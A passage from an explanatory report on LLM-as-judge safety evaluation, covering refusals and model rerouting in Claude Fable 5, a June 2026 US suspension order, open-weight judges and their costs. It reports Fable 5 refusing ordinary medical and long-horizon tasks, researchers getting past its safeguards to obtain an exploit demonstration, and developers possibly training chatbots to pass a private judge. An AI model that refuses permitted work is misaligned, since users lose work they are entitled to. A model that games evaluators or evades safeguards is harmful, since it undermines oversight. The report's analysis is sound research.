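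A model may decline to judge a response even when no filter blocks the request. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, reports that the cautious design of many models makes them less suitable for judging other models' responses, particularly in languages with little training data.

A filter can have a large effect on a model's score, although the evidence about Fable 5 comes from tests in which it answered questions instead of judging answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the testing company Vals AI's results for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second-highest of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but 55.56%, which ranked 94th, when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 had apparently supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

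Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions in six of the sets, with the highest rate on a test of rare-disease diagnosis. The published totals imply that it refused none in the other two. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. On MedQA, a medical licensing exam, 83% of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused were ones that all three comparison models answered correctly.

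The filter was also inconsistent. The rare-disease set includes three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source, and Fable 5 answered two and refused one. If a judge's filter were this inconsistent, two chatbots could give equally good answers and only one would receive a verdict.

Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of rerouting. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, which they thought contradicted Anthropic's description of the fallback. A simpler explanation is that they used the API, where, according to the system card, Anthropic blocks flagged requests unless the developer has turned on the fallback.

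Rerouting can also happen partway through a job. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. In a Petri audit, where a model plays the auditor over many turns, a safeguard could similarly switch the auditor to another model mid-conversation.

The filters also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a narrower biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute, so a judge called Fable 5 was a different combination of models in August than in June. Most of the improvement was in everyday health and educational questions, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the substitute. On a benchmark about biological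 weapons, most of the fallbacks would probably have remained, but with Opus 5 answering instead of Opus 4.8.

The problem persists in later models. The biotechnology company LatchBio reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that this successor refused every long-horizon task in the company's own benchmarks and nearly all the biosecurity tasks.

Data retention also restricts researchers who need to keep test questions secret. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on the model under that condition. The same condition would apply to anyone who sent a private safety benchmark to Fable 5 for judging.

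Teams can handle much of this by saving the name of the model that returned each verdict, counting the blocked items by topic, and having a second judge or a person score those items. Saving the model's name takes some care in Claude Code, which records a switch between models in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

A government can withdraw a judge faster than its maker normally would. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported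 that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. When Anthropic chooses to retire a model, it promises at least 60 days' notice.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from the company whose model the government had just shut down, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy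 its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions warnings from companies besides Amazon. But if Anthropic is right, a minor finding was enough to remove a leading model worldwide.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, though customers of the large cloud platforms got it back slightly later. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days, some users reported worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Researchers who used Fable 5 before and after the suspension should treat the two versions as different judges until tests on an anchor set show that they judge alike.

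The damage to research that used models as judges was probably limited. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few studies can have depended on it, and groups that used an older Claude model lost nothing. Ordinary changes in availability also disrupt research. Li and colleagues collected their main set of answers in May 2026 and ran a robustness check in August. By then, two models that the order didn't apply to, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5.3, were no longer available on OpenRouter, the service they used, so the check covers 13 of the original 16 configurations.

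A similar order against a model that many groups already used as a judge would do more harm. All of them would lose it on the same evening, before they could run it and its replacement on the same answers. Teams should therefore routinely score a sample with a second judge, rather than wait for a retirement notice, so that they already have the comparison when they need it.

The US government also intervened with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June order an escalation and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would hurt researchers outside the United States. In June, Anthropic had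 to cut off everyone, which gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted. A company that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans and exclude everyone else for much longer.

### What a stored copy protects

A group that runs a stored copy of an open-weight judge on its own machines has a fixed version that nobody can retire. No outside company can reroute its requests or keep copies of its test questions. A local copy also avoids filters that run on the supplier's service, like the one that blocked Opus 4.8 in Li and colleagues' test, although the model may still refuse because of its training.

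Open-weight models can still face legal restrictions. Developers attach terms to them, and Henderson and Lemley give the example of Meta's rules for Llama 2, which prohibit certain high-risk uses. A government could also ban an open-weight model, but it would have to enforce the ban against everyone with a copy, whereas one letter to Anthropic was enough to stop all use of Fable 5.

These protections apply only to copies people control. Renting an open-weight model from a host brings back most of the problem, since nearly all the silent changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted open-weight models. A team needs to save the software and settings along with the weights, because a different software version can give slightly different verdicts.

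If J were open-weight, its fault with stories would remain until somebody retrained it and persuaded the other users to switch. They could do this without J's maker, and researchers could examine J's internal workings to find out why it fails. But developers could examine it too, and a company that wanted a good score could run it privately as often as it liked and train its chatbot until J passed nearly everything. If J were hosted, its maker would at least have a record of such attempts.

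### Where open judges learned their standards

Many open judges were trained on judgments from proprietary models. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied training labels for Prometheus, JudgeLM and WildGuard, three well-known judges released in 2023 and 2024. The small StrongREJECT judge was also trained on labels from a hosted model. OpenAI does not control the weights of these open judges, but they largely imitate its models' judgments.

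Newer judges aren't necessarily more independent. Alloula and colleagues' tests included three specialist open-weight safety judges: Meta's Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard. The NVIDIA model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with additional training on "semi-synthetic" examples, so models also wrote some of its training data. A group that chose gpt-oss-safeguard to escape dependence on OpenAI would control which version it used but might keep much of the company's view of what counts as harmful.

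General-purpose open models can adopt a closed model's standards in less visible ways. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward source, and Olmo 3 was trained partly on GPT-4.1's choices. Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes, even without a direct link between them.

How much the source of an open judge's training labels matters depends on why a group wants the judge. It hardly matters for rerunning a 2026 experiment in 2030, but it matters a great deal for getting a second opinion on GPT-5.5's verdicts, because a judge that learned from an OpenAI model may repeat OpenAI models' errors. In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured student models they had trained indirectly, through another model, almost as strongly as those they had trained directly.

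The best way to end an open judge's dependence on closed models is to train or correct it with human labels. Contract terms may restrict training it on a closed model's verdicts instead. Anthropic appears to allow a small classifier trained on Claude's verdicts, but a judge that writes out its reasoning could count as a model for open-ended writing and so might not be allowed. Human labels avoid that uncertainty but cost far more.

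### Accuracy and running costs

The objection that open-weight judges are worse than proprietary ones is much weaker than it used to be. Open-weight judges did as well as some proprietary ones, or better, in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, on AgentJudgeBench and in Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals. None of these tested safety judgments, though, and Mistral's update shows that an open judge can be useless for a particular task.

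*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 with the proprietary models GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude as judges, using prompts of different lengths. A group choosing a judge will probably learn more from trying several prompts on its own labelled answers than from knowing whether the weights are public.

A judge's running cost depends mostly on its size. At the usual precision, a model needs about two gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. Among the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested, Nemotron-Safety-Guard (8 billion parameters) needs about 16 gigabytes and Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) about 24, so either fits comfortably on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B needs about 470 gigabytes, plus room for the text it processes, which takes about eight such chips. Compressing the weights would reduce that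 number but might also reduce accuracy.

Suppose renting each chip costs $3 an hour and the eight together return one verdict per second. An hour then costs $24 and produces 3,600 verdicts, or about two-thirds of a cent each. That is within the range Lambert gives for labels from a strong hosted model. The actual cost per verdict depends on the length of the answers and on rental prices, and idle chips cost as much as busy ones. A group that judges a thousand answers a month can rent the machines for less than half an hour a month, but it also needs somebody who can set them up, and for many small groups that person's time will cost more than the chips.

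A sensible compromise is for a team to use the most accurate judge and store an open-weight judge as a reference. Both score the same few hundred answers, including some on topics that trigger filters. If the supplier withdraws the hosted judge, the team can estimate how much its scores will change when it switches. The comparison costs a few dollars at most.

The team should also find out who labelled the open judge's training data. If those labels came from the hosted judge, agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right.
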